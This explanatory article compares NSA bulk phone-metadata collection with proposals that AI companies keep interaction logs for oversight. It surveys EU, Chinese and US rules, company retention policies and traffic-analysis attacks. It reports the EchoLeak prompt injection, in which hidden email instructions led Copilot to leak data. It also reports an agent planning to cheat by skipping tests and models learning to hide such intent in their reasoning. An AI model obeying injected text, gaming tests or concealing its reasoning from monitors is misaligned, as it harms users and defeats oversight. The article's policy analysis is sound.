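# Bulk communications metadata collection as a precedent for keeping AI interaction logs for oversight

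## What was bulk metadata collection, and what is an AI interaction log?

In bulk communications metadata collection, a government gathers records about the communications of a whole population, most of whom are not suspected of anything. *Metadata* is data about a communication, such as who took part, when, for how long and from where. *Content* is what the people said or wrote. The best-known example comes from the United States, where the National Security Agency (NSA) collected records of Americans' phone calls from 2001 to 2015 and searched them for unknown associates of terrorism suspects. The public found out in June 2013, when *The Guardian* reported on the collection using secret documents from Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor.

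An AI interaction log is a stored record of an AI system's inputs, outputs and actions with software tools, along with the related account and time data. AI companies routinely create these logs when running their products. A newer question is whether the law should require companies to keep them so that authorities can search them later. The phone programme is the most obvious precedent, but the comparison is limited because the government held those records in its own database and they contained no content, whereas companies hold AI logs, which consist largely of content.

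### The Section 215 programme

The American programme took its name from Section 215 of the Patriot Act, which Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Section 215 let the FBI ask the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court (the FISA court) to order a business to produce any "tangible things" relevant to an authorised investigation. The court approves and reviews intelligence surveillance, mostly in secret. From 2006 it accepted that nearly all the call records of certain phone companies were "relevant", an interpretation that the government's privacy watchdog later rejected.

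The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a watchdog, calls collection "bulk" when no specific search term or individual suspicion limits it. By this definition, an agency that starts from named targets can gather a very large volume of data without collecting in bulk.

The government asked the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to renew the programme roughly every 90 days. The court responded with a primary order, which set the rules for the NSA, and secondary orders to individual companies. Under the court's *Primary Order* (2013), which a judge signed on 25 April, companies had to send the NSA an electronic copy of their new call records every day until the order expired in July.

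Each record listed the calling and receiving numbers and the time and duration of the call. It could also include an IMSI number (identifying a mobile subscription), an IMEI number (identifying a handset), a calling-card number, and a trunk identifier (a code for the line that carried the call between exchanges). The court excluded the content of calls and the subscriber's name, address and financial details. At the NSA's request, the companies also removed the location of the mobile phone mast. Leaving out names gave subscribers little protection, because the government could look up a number in a reverse directory or subpoena the subscriber's details.

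The government probably collected fewer records than the order's phrase "all call detail records" suggests. Senator Richard Blumenthal told a February 2014 hearing, printed as the Senate Judiciary Committee's *The Report of the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board* (2015), that the government had perhaps collected only 30 percent of calls. The programme was still bulk collection, because it collected call records whether or not anyone on the call was under suspicion.

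The NSA kept the records on its own secure networks and had to destroy them within five years. It could keep records longer if they had turned up in a search. Each search, or *query*, started from what the NSA called a seed, usually a phone number. Before an analyst could use a seed, one of 22 designated NSA officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that it was associated with a terrorist organisation named in the court's order. This standard requires facts that would make a prudent person suspicious, rather than proof. Under the 2013 order, no judge had to approve individual seeds. If an American probably used the number, NSA lawyers also had to check that the suspicion did not rest solely on activity that the First Amendment protects, such as speech or worship. Approval lasted 180 days for an American's number and a year for any other. Numbers already under surveillance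 because the FISA court had found probable cause needed no separate approval.

### Contact chaining

A query returned more than the seed's own calls because analysts used *contact chaining*. They went from the seed to every number in contact with it (the first hop), then to every number in contact with those (the second hop). Until January 2014, the rules also allowed a third hop.

Suppose that every number has 75 contacts that the chain has not yet reached. The hops then add:

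- first hop: 75 numbers
- second hop: 75 × 75 = 5,625 numbers
- third hop: 75 × 75 × 75 = 421,875 numbers

In general, with *d* new contacts per number, hop *h* adds *d*^*h* numbers. The first two hops reach 5,700 numbers, and the third brings the total to 427,575. One suspicious number was thus enough to bring in records for a medium-sized city's worth of numbers, and only that number, the seed, had to meet the suspicion standard.

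In real phone networks, the true figure can be lower or higher than this arithmetic suggests. Friends share friends, so many of the "new" contacts are repeats, which lowers the figure. Shared numbers raise it. In *MetaPhone*, Mayer and Mutchler (2013) collected phone records from several hundred volunteers with Android phones, only two of whom had ever called each other. Over 90 percent of the volunteers belonged to a single connected network, though the researchers had expected them to be mostly unconnected. The average participant was within two hops of more than a tenth of the others. The links ran through numbers that many people call. T-Mobile's voicemail line alone connected 17.5 percent of the participants, and telemarketers and the shared numbers behind Skype calls also linked people.

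The volunteers were not a representative sample, and nobody outside the government knew what the NSA's seeds looked like, so the study could not put firm bounds on the programme's reach. The NSA could also reduce that reach by removing high-volume numbers from the store. The court let technicians search for them for this purpose, though Mayer and Mutchler found nothing in its published opinions that required their removal. A later version of the research had more than 800 participants, 250,000 calls and 1.2 million texts. From these, the researchers estimated that two hops from one seed could take in roughly 25,000 people, according to Stanford News' *Stanford computer scientists show telephone metadata can reveal surprisingly sensitive personal information* (2016). That is more than four times the figure obtained by assuming 75 contacts per person and multiplying.

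In 2012 the FISA court approved an automated process that ran all the approved seeds through the full collection and copied everything within the permitted hops into a second database, the "corporate store". Trained staff could search the corporate store for any valid foreign intelligence purpose, without starting from a suspicious number. The court required an auditable record whenever someone searched the full collection for intelligence, but it exempted access to the results of approved queries. The suspicion standard therefore applied only to the first search. The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. If each produced 421,875 numbers with no overlap, the results would cover more than 120 million phone numbers.

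### From secret programme to repeal

The account of the early years comes from *Statement of David Medine* (2014), the testimony that the Oversight Board's chairman gave to Congress soon after the Board finished its investigation.

- **Late 2001.** The NSA begins to collect phone records in bulk on presidential authority alone, which the president renews every 30 to 45 days.
- **May 2006.** The FISA court approves the programme under Section 215. The judge issues detailed rules but no opinion explaining why the collection is lawful. The court's first such opinion comes in August 2013.
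- **5 June 2013.** *The Guardian* reveals the programme.
- **January 2014.** President Obama cuts the permitted hops from three to two and, as The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2014) announced, directs that analysts query the database only after a judicial finding, except in a true emergency.
- **28 November 2015.** Bulk collection under Section 215 ends. Under the USA Freedom Act, phone companies keep the records and search them for the government on numbers that the FISA court has approved.

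Three other surveillance powers often come up alongside Section 215. The NSA's bulk internet metadata programme, which the FISA court approved in 2004 under a different provision, collected the addressing data of emails and other internet messages rather than phone records. The Home Office's *Bulk acquisition of communications data code of practice* (2025) describes Britain's bulk acquisition power, which covers internet use and device locations as well as calls. British agencies may use it against serious crime as well as threats to national security. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets the US government target foreigners abroad and intercept the content of their communications without individual warrants, including their messages with Americans.

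### What an AI log contains

Every phone record has the same few fields, but the contents of an AI log depend on what the system does. Logs are longest for *AI agents*, which carry out tasks by taking actions such as browsing, running code or sending messages. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) write that an investigator would want an agent's log to include every input and output of both the AI model and the software around it after an accident.

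A *system prompt* is a standing instruction that a company places ahead of whatever the user types. A *reasoning trace* is the working a model writes out before it answers or acts. *Scaffolding* is the ordinary code that passes text to the model, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and filters the results. Each piece of scaffolding can produce its own log, and so can a second AI model that checks the first model's work.

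The table applies these fields to three invented cases. In the first, a woman asks a chatbot about the side effects of a medicine and uploads a photograph of the label. In the second, a shop uses an agent to answer customers' emails and pay refunds. In the third, an engineer at an AI developer has a model work overnight on a bug in the company's training code. This is an example of *internal deployment*, a developer's use of its own AI systems inside the company.

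| Field | Consumer chat | Agent working for a business | Model inside its developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's rules on tone and safety | The shop's refund policy | The research team's standing instructions |
| User's input | Her question and the photograph | A customer's complaint | The engineer's request, or a message from another AI agent |
| Outside information | Web pages about the medicine | Order histories and earlier emails | Source code and test results |
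| Reasoning trace | Working towards an answer | Working on whether the customer qualifies | Possible causes of the fault and plans to fix it |
| Tool actions | Perhaps a web search | Database look-ups, refunds, emails | Changes to files, test runs, new computing jobs |
| Output | The answer on her screen | The reply to the customer | Repaired code and a summary |
| Automatic checks | A safety filter's verdict | A block on refunds above a limit | Alerts about unusual access |
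| Metadata | Her account, the time, a rough location, the model version | The shop's account, a session number, the time | A staff or machine account, the time, perhaps an unreleased model's name |

Only the last row resembles what the NSA collected. The logs also cover different people. The chat log is about the person who typed, and it may be as frank as a conversation with a doctor. The shop's log covers many customers who have no account with the AI company and may not know that an AI system read their emails. The internal log may cover few or no members of the public, and its sensitive contents are mostly the company's own code, research and employees' work.

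Investigators can use these logs to answer questions they could not answer otherwise. In 2025 researchers reported a flaw, EchoLeak, in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office work. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and when Copilot processed it, Copilot would disclose confidential data without the user doing anything. The public advisories explained the outcome, but not whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as foreign and complied anyway. Ezell and colleagues argue that an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts, the model's reasoning trace and its output to find out. A list of times and accounts would not show which had happened.

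Even a full log has gaps. A model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer, so the logged reasoning is evidence about why a system acted but may not show the actual cause. Some events also happen outside the log. If an agent works in a web browser, the log of today's session may not show that the user or the agent agreed to a website's data policy last week.

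### Recording, retaining, giving access, searching

People arguing about surveillance or AI logs often conflate four acts that the law can treat separately. *Recording* is making an entry, *retaining* is keeping it, *giving access* is letting someone other than the holder obtain or inspect it, and *searching* is running a query over the stored entries.

Phone companies logged calls to bill for them and to detect fraud. They retained the records partly because federal rules required them to keep billing records for long-distance calls for 18 months. This is a *retention duty*, a legal duty to keep records for a set time, regardless of who may later see them. Section 215, as the FISA court applied it, supplied an *access power*, a legal power to obtain or inspect records that someone else holds. The government used this power to copy all the records. NSA analysts then searched the copy, subject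 to *access controls*, the rules and technical barriers that determine who may search and for what reason.

The 2015 reform shows that these acts can be separated. Phone companies went on recording and retaining as before, but the government stopped receiving a continuous copy, and the companies took over the searching. According to the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Fact Sheet* (2015), NSA analysts lost all access to the agency's old records on 28 November 2015, but the agency still had to preserve those at issue in continuing lawsuits. British law makes a similar distinction within a single warrant. The Home Office treats obtaining data in bulk and selecting some of it for examination as separate steps, and officials may select data only for operational purposes that the warrant specifies.

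AI companies already make different choices at each point. In 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, also offered approved customers "zero data retention", under which the company by default stores nothing after processing a request. A legal power to access logs is of little use against such a customer's account, because there is nothing to hand over. Conversely, a law could make a company keep its logs for years but give no authority the right to see them. Ezell and colleagues recommend a middle course in which developers keep complete logs for an initial period, put redacted extracts in incident reports and release fuller versions to investigators on request.

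The distinction matters because different acts carry different dangers. A thief can steal whatever a company retains, even if no official ever has access to it. *Purpose creep*, the use of data for purposes beyond the one it was collected for, becomes possible once records exist, but it happens through decisions about access and searching. A person who objects to the government holding a copy of everyone's chats may not object to a rule that a developer keep records of its own internal models for a year. Someone who fears that people will stop asking chatbots about their illnesses may object to the recording itself, and strict limits on searching will not address that fear.

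## Who must keep AI logs now, and what has been proposed?

No law enacted in the United States or the European Union requires frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, to keep all their users' conversations for government audit. The EU has passed a narrower requirement to keep logs from "high-risk" AI systems for at least six months, but it will not apply until December 2027. China already requires online services to keep network logs for at least six months. The main American bills deal with audit papers, test results and the models themselves, and one would limit how long companies may keep chats. For now, companies mostly set their own policies on how long to keep chatbot conversations.

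### The EU's six-month minimum

The logging requirements in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These are mainly AI used as a safety component in regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive uses listed in an annex to the Act, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. Ordinary chatbots usually fall outside both categories.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's guide *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. Providers are the companies that develop such a system or sell it under their own name. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same duty for deployers, the organisations that use the system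 in their work.

Providers and deployers must keep logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other EU or national law, especially data protection law, sets a different rule. They need only keep logs "under their control". If a hospital runs a provider's software on its own servers and sends nothing back, only the hospital has to keep the logs.

The Act doesn't specify how much of a conversation such a log must contain. It refers to "events" and to making the system's functioning traceable, but lists specific fields only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places: the times of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match, and the people who checked the result. For a recruitment tool, a provider might log every application and answer in full, or only the time, the model version and the score.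 Technical standards should eventually settle much of this. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had been published by then, and it covers quality management.

Under Article 21 of the Act, a provider must give a competent authority access to its logs when the authority makes a reasoned request. The company keeps the logs, and authorities do not automatically receive new ones. The NSA, by contrast, received new phone records every day without naming specific people.

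The missing standards are also why the duty has not started. It was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and EU legislators postponed the rules. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* reports that the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026. The high-risk rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

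Even then, the Act would probably not require six months of logs for the chatbot that answers a medical question, the shop's refund agent or the model its developer uses internally to repair code. But a company that sold the same underlying model as a tool for ranking job applicants would have to log that use.

Separate EU rules for the general-purpose models underneath such products require providers to report serious incidents if their models pose "systemic risk". Ezell and colleagues quote the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these providers, under which a report would give the chain of events "as far as it is reconstructable". Under that wording, a developer that deletes its logs quickly can submit a less detailed report, because it will have fewer records from which to reconstruct events.

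### China's rules

China has record-keeping duties in both general internet law and rules written for AI. Its Cybersecurity Law, in force since 2017, requires network operators to keep network logs for at least six months. Under the 2023 Interim Measures for generative AI services, a provider that discovers a user breaking the law through its service must keep the relevant records and report the matter to the authorities. The measures also forbid providers from unlawfully keeping inputs and usage records that could identify a user. Under labelling rules in force since September 2025, a provider may supply AI-generated content without a visible label if a user asks for it, but must log who received it and keep that log for at least six months.

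These duties cover far more services than the EU's because they do not depend on a high-risk category. The duty to report users also means the state can get particular people's records without an official having to ask first. But a network log can contain much less than a transcript, and none of these provisions expressly requires a provider to keep every prompt and answer.

### Four American bills

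American legislators have treated AI records differently in four bills, three from July 2026 and one from 2024, none of which has become law. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which would create federal oversight of frontier developers. Senator Mark Warner introduced the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act* (2026), or Secure AI Act, on 21 July, according to the Senate's official record. Representative Valerie Foushee's bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *People-First Chatbot Act* (2026), concerns users' privacy. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), known as SB 1047, in September 2024.

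| Bill | What companies would keep or hand over | Period | Who in government could see it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Risk assessments of the largest developers, with supporting materials | At least 5 years | Commerce Department and Attorney General, on request |
| Secure AI Act | Model weights and the software needed to run the model | Access from at least 21 days before release | NSA |
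| People-First Chatbot Act | Users' chat logs | At most 5 years, with exceptions | Any government body, but only with a wiretap-style warrant |
| SB 1047 | Large computing customers' identities, internet addresses and access times; records of compliance | 7 years for records of compliance | California's Attorney General, on request, for records of compliance |

#### Audit records under the FRONTIER Act

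The FRONTIER Act has the most detailed record-keeping clauses. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Its heaviest duties fall on "very large" developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor that the Commerce Department licenses. The assessor would report at least every six months on whether the developer was adequately controlling catastrophic risks, including those from internal deployment. It could demand unredacted records and access to staff and systems when its work reasonably required them.

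The developer and the assessor would each have to keep an unredacted copy of each report and its supporting materials for at least five years. The Commerce Department's under secretary for AI security and the US Attorney General could obtain these records on request, without a judge's approval.

No clause in the bill requires developers to keep users' chats, but some chats could reach the government anyway. Suppose an assessor reads 5,000 flagged conversations to check whether a developer's filters catch requests for help with biological weapons. The bill does not define "supporting materials", but if the term covers those conversations, the developer and the assessor must keep them for five years, even if the developer would normally delete them sooner, and the Attorney General may ask for them. The developer may redact personal information from the public version of a report, but the government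 is entitled to the unredacted version.

The bill's penalty clause also seems to contain a drafting error. A very large developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for breaking any of several listed subsections, but the list omits those on record-keeping and government access to unredacted materials. It does include a subsection that places no duty on developers and instead lets state attorneys general sign up to receive reports. Under the current text, an assessor that threw away its records could lose its licence, but a developer that did the same would not clearly face a fine.

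A second, lighter form of inspection would apply to developers that have more than $50 million in revenue and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. They would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they were following their own published safety framework. The auditor could see any records reasonably necessary for the audit, but the developer could require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying or note-taking. Unlike the NSA's phone programme, this arrangement would not create a second database that someone could steal or search.

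Developers would also have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. These incidents include loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A developer could hardly detect such deception without logs of what the model had done, but the bill lets developers decide how much to record. The under secretary could issue regulations requiring more information in incident reports, which might in time create pressure for fuller logs. States could do little to require such logs, because the bill would stop them from imposing new duties on AI developers for catastrophic-risk disclosure, external audits or incident reporting.

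In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed federal legislation that would create a similar need for records. His outline includes mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators stationed inside frontier laboratories. These evaluators could watch a model as it works, but would need stored logs to learn what it did earlier. The most important logs for this purpose would come from internal deployment, so they would expose few members of the public.

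#### Customer records under SB 1047

SB 1047 came closest to requiring records like those the NSA collected. It would have made operators of large computing clusters keep the internet addresses that certain customers used for access or administration, with the date and time of each action. Operators would also have had to record each such customer's identity, means of payment, email address and telephone details. All of this is metadata, and operators would not have had to record what the customer's model produced.

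The rule would have caught very few customers, however. It applied only when a customer used enough computing power to train a "covered model", which at first meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million. A cluster had to be capable of at least 10^20 operations per second. At that speed, training such a model would take

10^26 ÷ 10^20 = 10^6 seconds, or about 11.6 days,

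with the whole cluster running at its theoretical maximum. A person using a chatbot would never come near this. The bill also let operators accept corporate contact details in place of information about particular employees.

Its access clause was less precise. Operators had to keep "appropriate records of actions taken under this section" for seven years and give them to the state's Attorney General on request. The clause clearly covered a company's policies and its checks on customers. It may also have covered access times and internet addresses, but that is open to dispute because the bill put those in a separate paragraph that set no retention period.

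SB 1047's requirements for developers focused on testing. Developers would have had to record how they tested a model for dangers, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests, and keep that record for as long as the model was available plus five years. They would also have had to take reasonable care that a model's actions, and any critical harm those actions caused, could be reliably traced back to it. That would have been hard without some kind of logs, though the bill did not specify which kind. SB 53, the frontier AI law that California did enact in 2025, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to keep for five years whatever they redact from their published documents. It does not require them to keep chats.

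#### Access to models for the NSA

The Secure AI Act would require companies to give the NSA, which ran the phone programme, access to each frontier model at least 21 days before release. The NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center would get access to the model's weights (the numbers, set by training, that determine how the model responds) and the software needed to run it, so the NSA could put its own questions to the model. The access clause does not cover other people's conversations with the model, which makes the Act less comparable to the phone programme than the NSA's role in both suggests.

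Under an executive order of June 2026, companies may offer models to the government for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. Warner's bill would replace this voluntary arrangement with a compulsory one, and a company that withheld access could be fined at least $100,000 a day. According to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, the bill would not require government approval before release or make a company fix what the tests found. The firm thought the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form before the current Congress ends.

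Another part of the bill would let companies, researchers and others send information on AI security and safety incidents to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. The agency would have to protect the confidentiality of anyone affected. Because sharing would be voluntary, someone investigating an accident would depend on what the company had kept and what it chose to share.

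#### A limit on chat logs

The People-First Chatbot Act addresses the opposite concern, that companies keep too much. It would bar chatbot providers from keeping a user's chat log for more than five years, selling it, or using it to target advertising. Users could demand a copy of their logs or have them deleted. Providers could train on an adult's chats only with that person's consent, and could not train on a minor's chats at all.

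Five years is a loose limit, far longer than the 30 days that some companies choose by default. The restriction on government access is much stricter. No government body could compel a provider to hand over chats without a warrant under the federal wiretap statute. To issue one, a judge must normally find probable cause that someone is committing a listed crime, and must also find that ordinary investigative methods have failed, would probably fail or would be too dangerous. A regulator checking whether a company's safety systems work could not meet that test, because it would have no suspect.

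This bill and the FRONTIER Act would therefore conflict if Congress passed both unchanged. Without a warrant, the Attorney General could ask for an assessment's supporting materials but could not compel access to any chats among them. The two would conflict less on retention, since the five-year cap allows longer storage when another law requires it. The deletion right has no such exception. Someone who had used a chatbot to plan a crime could ask the provider to erase the conversation before any investigator knew to look for it, and the provider would have to comply unless another law overrode the request.

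### The records an accident investigator would need

Ezell and colleagues consider which records to keep so that investigators can explain why an AI agent caused harm, using aviation accident investigation as one of their models. The developer may have trained or built the agent badly, the task or its surroundings may have made failure likely, or the agent may have overlooked or misread something. The researchers identify records that would help test each explanation, and many of these records are not conversations.

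The researchers want developers to record what an agent tried to do with each tool, what information came back, what errors occurred and where the agent got its passwords or permissions. They also want a record of the tool's state before and after, such as the contents of a shopping basket. For example, a customer-service agent might look up people's orders through another company's system, which limits the number of requests it accepts. On busy days the system might refuse the agent's request, so the agent would give generic advice without seeing the order history. The refused request would appear in the record of tool use but not in the conversation, which would show only that the advice was poor.

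Other failures originate in a model's training. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o excessively flattering. The company suspected that several training changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, had caused the problem in combination. Stored chats could reveal the flattery, but finding its cause would require a history of those changes. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend a change log for every model version, covering the training data, human feedback, learning methods and surrounding code. To rerun an incident, an investigator would also need the exact version and settings, and sometimes access to the model itself.

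Their case for keeping reasoning traces, also called chains of thought, rests partly on an evaluation in which one of OpenAI's agents wrote in its reasoning that it planned to cheat by skipping software tests. But the same research found that when developers penalised a model in training for reasoning about cheating, it could learn to hide the intention while still misbehaving. A rule that made developers store reasoning traces would therefore be less useful if they also trained their models to produce innocent-looking ones.

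The researchers propose that developers extend the initial period of full retention when an investigation requires it. They say developers could also keep logs longer in riskier settings, even without a reported incident, such as when agents help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's account, or view material about weapons. This rule is narrower than keeping everything, but it would still cover many people who are not suspected of anything, because asking for help with money is common. The researchers suggest replacing names in the logs with anonymous identifiers, which helps less when the text itself reveals who is writing.

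The proposal is persuasive about which records can be used to answer which questions. But it does not show how often fuller logs would change an investigation's result, and it sets no length for the initial period, so a legislator cannot use it to judge whether 30 days is enough or two years is too long. The researchers also acknowledge that no secure system exists for sharing such records between organisations and that regulators may lack the expertise to interpret them.

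### What the companies keep

The main developers have no general legal duty to keep logs, so they set their own retention periods, which differ widely. The periods Ezell and colleagues reported for Anthropic, 30 days by default and two years for policy violations, date from May 2025. That August, Anthropic announced that it would keep chats for up to five years for consumers who allowed their chats to be used in training, and would continue to keep them for 30 days for those who refused. It could keep the scores that its automatic safety checks gave to flagged chats for up to seven years.

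OpenAI's policy in 2025 was to keep a ChatGPT conversation until the user deleted it and then remove it within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations. It normally kept inputs and outputs from businesses that built on its models for up to 30 days to detect abuse. Google kept conversations in its Gemini app for 18 months by default, and could keep them for up to three years if human reviewers had seen them.

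Keeping flagged chats longer makes sense for a company that wants to catch repeat offenders, but it has a drawback for outside oversight because the company's own filter determines which evidence survives. If the filter misses a new kind of attack and researchers discover it two months later, a 30-day log will already be gone. An innocent question that the filter flagged may stay on file for two years.

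Zero data retention can leave investigators with no log, so Ezell and colleagues suggest that developers reserve it for carefully selected customers, which could at least make misuse less likely. But zero-retention agreements, like ordinary deletion periods, generally allow storage that the law requires. In 2025, for example, a federal court ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT logs that it would otherwise have deleted. A statute could require preservation on a much larger scale without companies having to change their contracts.

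## Does the line between metadata and content hold for AI logs?

The distinction between metadata and content still holds for AI logs, but metadata is not harmless. Researchers inferred a heart condition and a gun purchase from telephone records alone. Metadata from a simple chatbot conversation reveals less than a phone record, but metadata from an agent that visits websites can reveal as much. A log without any text would omit much of what an investigator needs after an accident.

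### "Nobody is listening"

Two days after the phone programme became public, President Obama told the press that "nobody is listening to your telephone calls" (*Remarks on Health Insurance Reform and an Exchange With Reporters*, 2013). He said intelligence agencies looked at phone numbers and call lengths, without names or content, and would have to go to a federal judge before listening to anyone. He described the loss of privacy as modest.

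His description of the phone records was accurate, since the court's order excluded both content and subscribers' names. But whether the loss of privacy was modest depends on how much someone can learn from phone numbers and call durations.

Edward Felten, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued in a lawsuit against the programme that metadata could reveal a great deal. In *Declaration of Professor Edward W Felten* (2013), he explained that metadata was easier to analyse in bulk than recordings of calls. Phone numbers and times come in fixed formats, so software can sort and link them. To use recordings, an agency would have to transcribe many languages and accents, then work out what people meant. A suspect who says that a package will arrive next week might be talking about online shopping, drugs or a bomb. Felten estimated that the records of some 3 billion calls a day would take up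 only about 50 terabytes a year. Techdirt's *DOJ Tells Court To Toss Lawsuit Over NSA Spying* (2013) quoted his conclusion that "metadata is often a proxy for content".

Some officials also thought metadata was informative enough to justify drastic action. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* quotes former NSA director Michael Hayden as saying "we kill people based on metadata", apparently referring to drone strikes.

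### The Stanford telephone study

The MetaPhone study, which estimated how many people two hops could reach, also tested how much phone records reveal. Jonathan Mayer, Patrick Mutchler and John Mitchell published the final results, from 823 volunteers, in 2016. Their app collected logs of calls and texts, but not their content. It also collected information from participants' Facebook accounts, which the researchers used to check some of their guesses.

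*Your phone metadata is more revealing than you think* (Akpan, 2016) reports that automated searches of Facebook, Yelp and Google Places matched names to 32 percent of 30,000 randomly chosen phone numbers. With 70 minutes of Google searches and a records service that cost $19.95, the rate rose to 82 percent. Nobody could look up 30,000 numbers by hand in 70 minutes, so the higher figure must come from a much smaller sample. It still shows that matching names to phone numbers takes little time or money.

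The researchers could also infer facts that were not in the logs. They guessed where someone lived by identifying the businesses the person had called and taking the middle of the largest geographical cluster. According to Chicago Policy Review's *Metadata* (2016), this gave the right city for 57 percent of participants. They used the number of calls to identify romantic partners with 80 percent accuracy.

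Health was the most common sensitive subject. In an interim report on 546 participants, Mayer and Mutchler found that 57 percent had been in contact with a health service, 10 percent with a legal service and 8 percent with a religious organisation. They guessed participants' religion from the religious organisation each called most, and were right for 11 of the 15 people they could check.

Patterns of calls revealed more than single calls did. One participant spoke at length with cardiologists, received calls from a pharmacy and rang a hotline for a device that monitors irregular heartbeats. Another repeatedly called a shop specialising in AR rifles and the customer service line of a company that makes them. The researchers confirmed the first person's heart condition and the second person's gun ownership from public sources. In three other cases, the calls suggested multiple sclerosis, an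 abortion and a plan to grow cannabis. The researchers did not contact those people for confirmation because the subjects were sensitive.

These five cases do not show how often such inferences are right. Guesses about the home city were wrong for 43 percent of participants, and the religion test was tiny. Even with these errors, the study undermined Obama's reassurance by showing that anyone holding the records could learn some people's most private facts without listening to a call, and could form mistaken suspicions about others.

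### What AI metadata reveals

A law on AI logs could improve on Obama's promise by requiring that metadata be kept and the text deleted. The case for this is stronger for an ordinary chatbot than it was for phones. The Stanford inferences depended mainly on who was at the other end of the line. A call to a cardiologist is informative because most people do not call cardiologists. Everyone who uses a chatbot is in contact with the same company, so a record of the account, the time and the model version reveals little about the subject of the conversation, though it could still show that someone was awake at four every morning.

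More detailed metadata can give the subject away. McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, showed how an outsider could recognise the topic of an encrypted chat without decrypting it. The attack works as follows:

1. A chatbot's model generates its answer one *token* at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. Many services send tokens to the user as soon as they are ready, singly or in small batches.
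2. Encryption hides the text of each piece but barely changes its length. The encrypted size is the original size plus a constant.
3. Anyone who can watch the connection, such as an internet provider or the operator of a café's wifi, can record the sequence of sizes and the gaps between them.
4. The attacker asks the same chatbot many questions about a chosen topic and many about other things, records the traffic, and trains a classifier to tell the two groups apart.
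5. The attacker then runs the classifier on other people's traffic.

McDonald and Bar Or, both of Microsoft, chose the legality of money laundering as their topic. They put 100 phrasings of the question to 28 models, 100 times each, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They kept a fifth of the phrasings out of training to test whether a classifier could recognise new wording.

They scored the classifiers on *precision*, the share of flagged conversations that were about money laundering, and *recall*, the share of money-laundering conversations that the classifier flagged. On a combined measure where 100 percent is perfect, the best classifier scored above 97 percent for 17 of the 28 models, and the lowest score was 71 percent. For most models, the sizes alone were enough to identify conversations about money laundering.

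Few real conversations concern money laundering, so the researchers projected their results to a stream with 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. For 17 models, they projected that 5 to 20 percent of the target conversations could be caught with 100 percent precision.

This projection is less certain than it sounds. For several models, projected precision falls to 10.5 percent when the classifier has to catch half the target conversations. One false alarm among about 2,300 test questions would produce that drop, so "100 percent" probably means no false alarms in a test of roughly that size. Suppose the true rate is one false alarm in 10,000. Among a million unrelated conversations and 100 about money laundering, a classifier with 20 percent recall would flag 20 correctly and 100 wrongly, a precision of 17 percent. McDonald and Bar Or advise a conservative reading, though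 they expect attackers with more data, or with several conversations from the same person, to do better.

The researchers collected all their data before the companies responded. OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI then introduced defences, while some other companies declined or did not reply. One defence, which adds random padding to each piece of the answer, reduced the score for one model from 97.5 to 92.9 percent. The researchers thought this was probably enough to remove the practical risk from current techniques.

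Whisper Leak is about someone who watches network traffic and has no access to the company's logs. Its relevance to a retention law depends on how much detail the law requires. If companies had to store the size and time of every piece of an answer, their logs would preserve the same clues for years, possibly without the padding that hides them from outsiders. Storing only a start time and a total length would preserve far fewer clues.

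Agents leave more distinctive traces than chats do. Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, recorded encrypted traffic from chats and from teams of agents. Their classifier sorted chat prompts into six categories, such as coding and mathematics, with 77 percent accuracy. It sorted the agent teams' work into ten kinds of task with up to 91 percent accuracy, and could still detect the task from only one agent's traffic. The researchers used fairly small open models in a laboratory, and the classifier only had to choose from a fixed list, so identifying tasks in unrestricted traffic would be harder.

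The choice of agent can also be revealing. *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* (2025) describes an attack that identifies which agents someone uses from their encrypted traffic, then combines those choices over time to infer personal attributes. Someone who regularly uses an agent built for managing diabetes reveals about as much as someone who calls a diabetes clinic. A company's log would usually record which agent was used, so anyone holding the log would not need to infer it from traffic.

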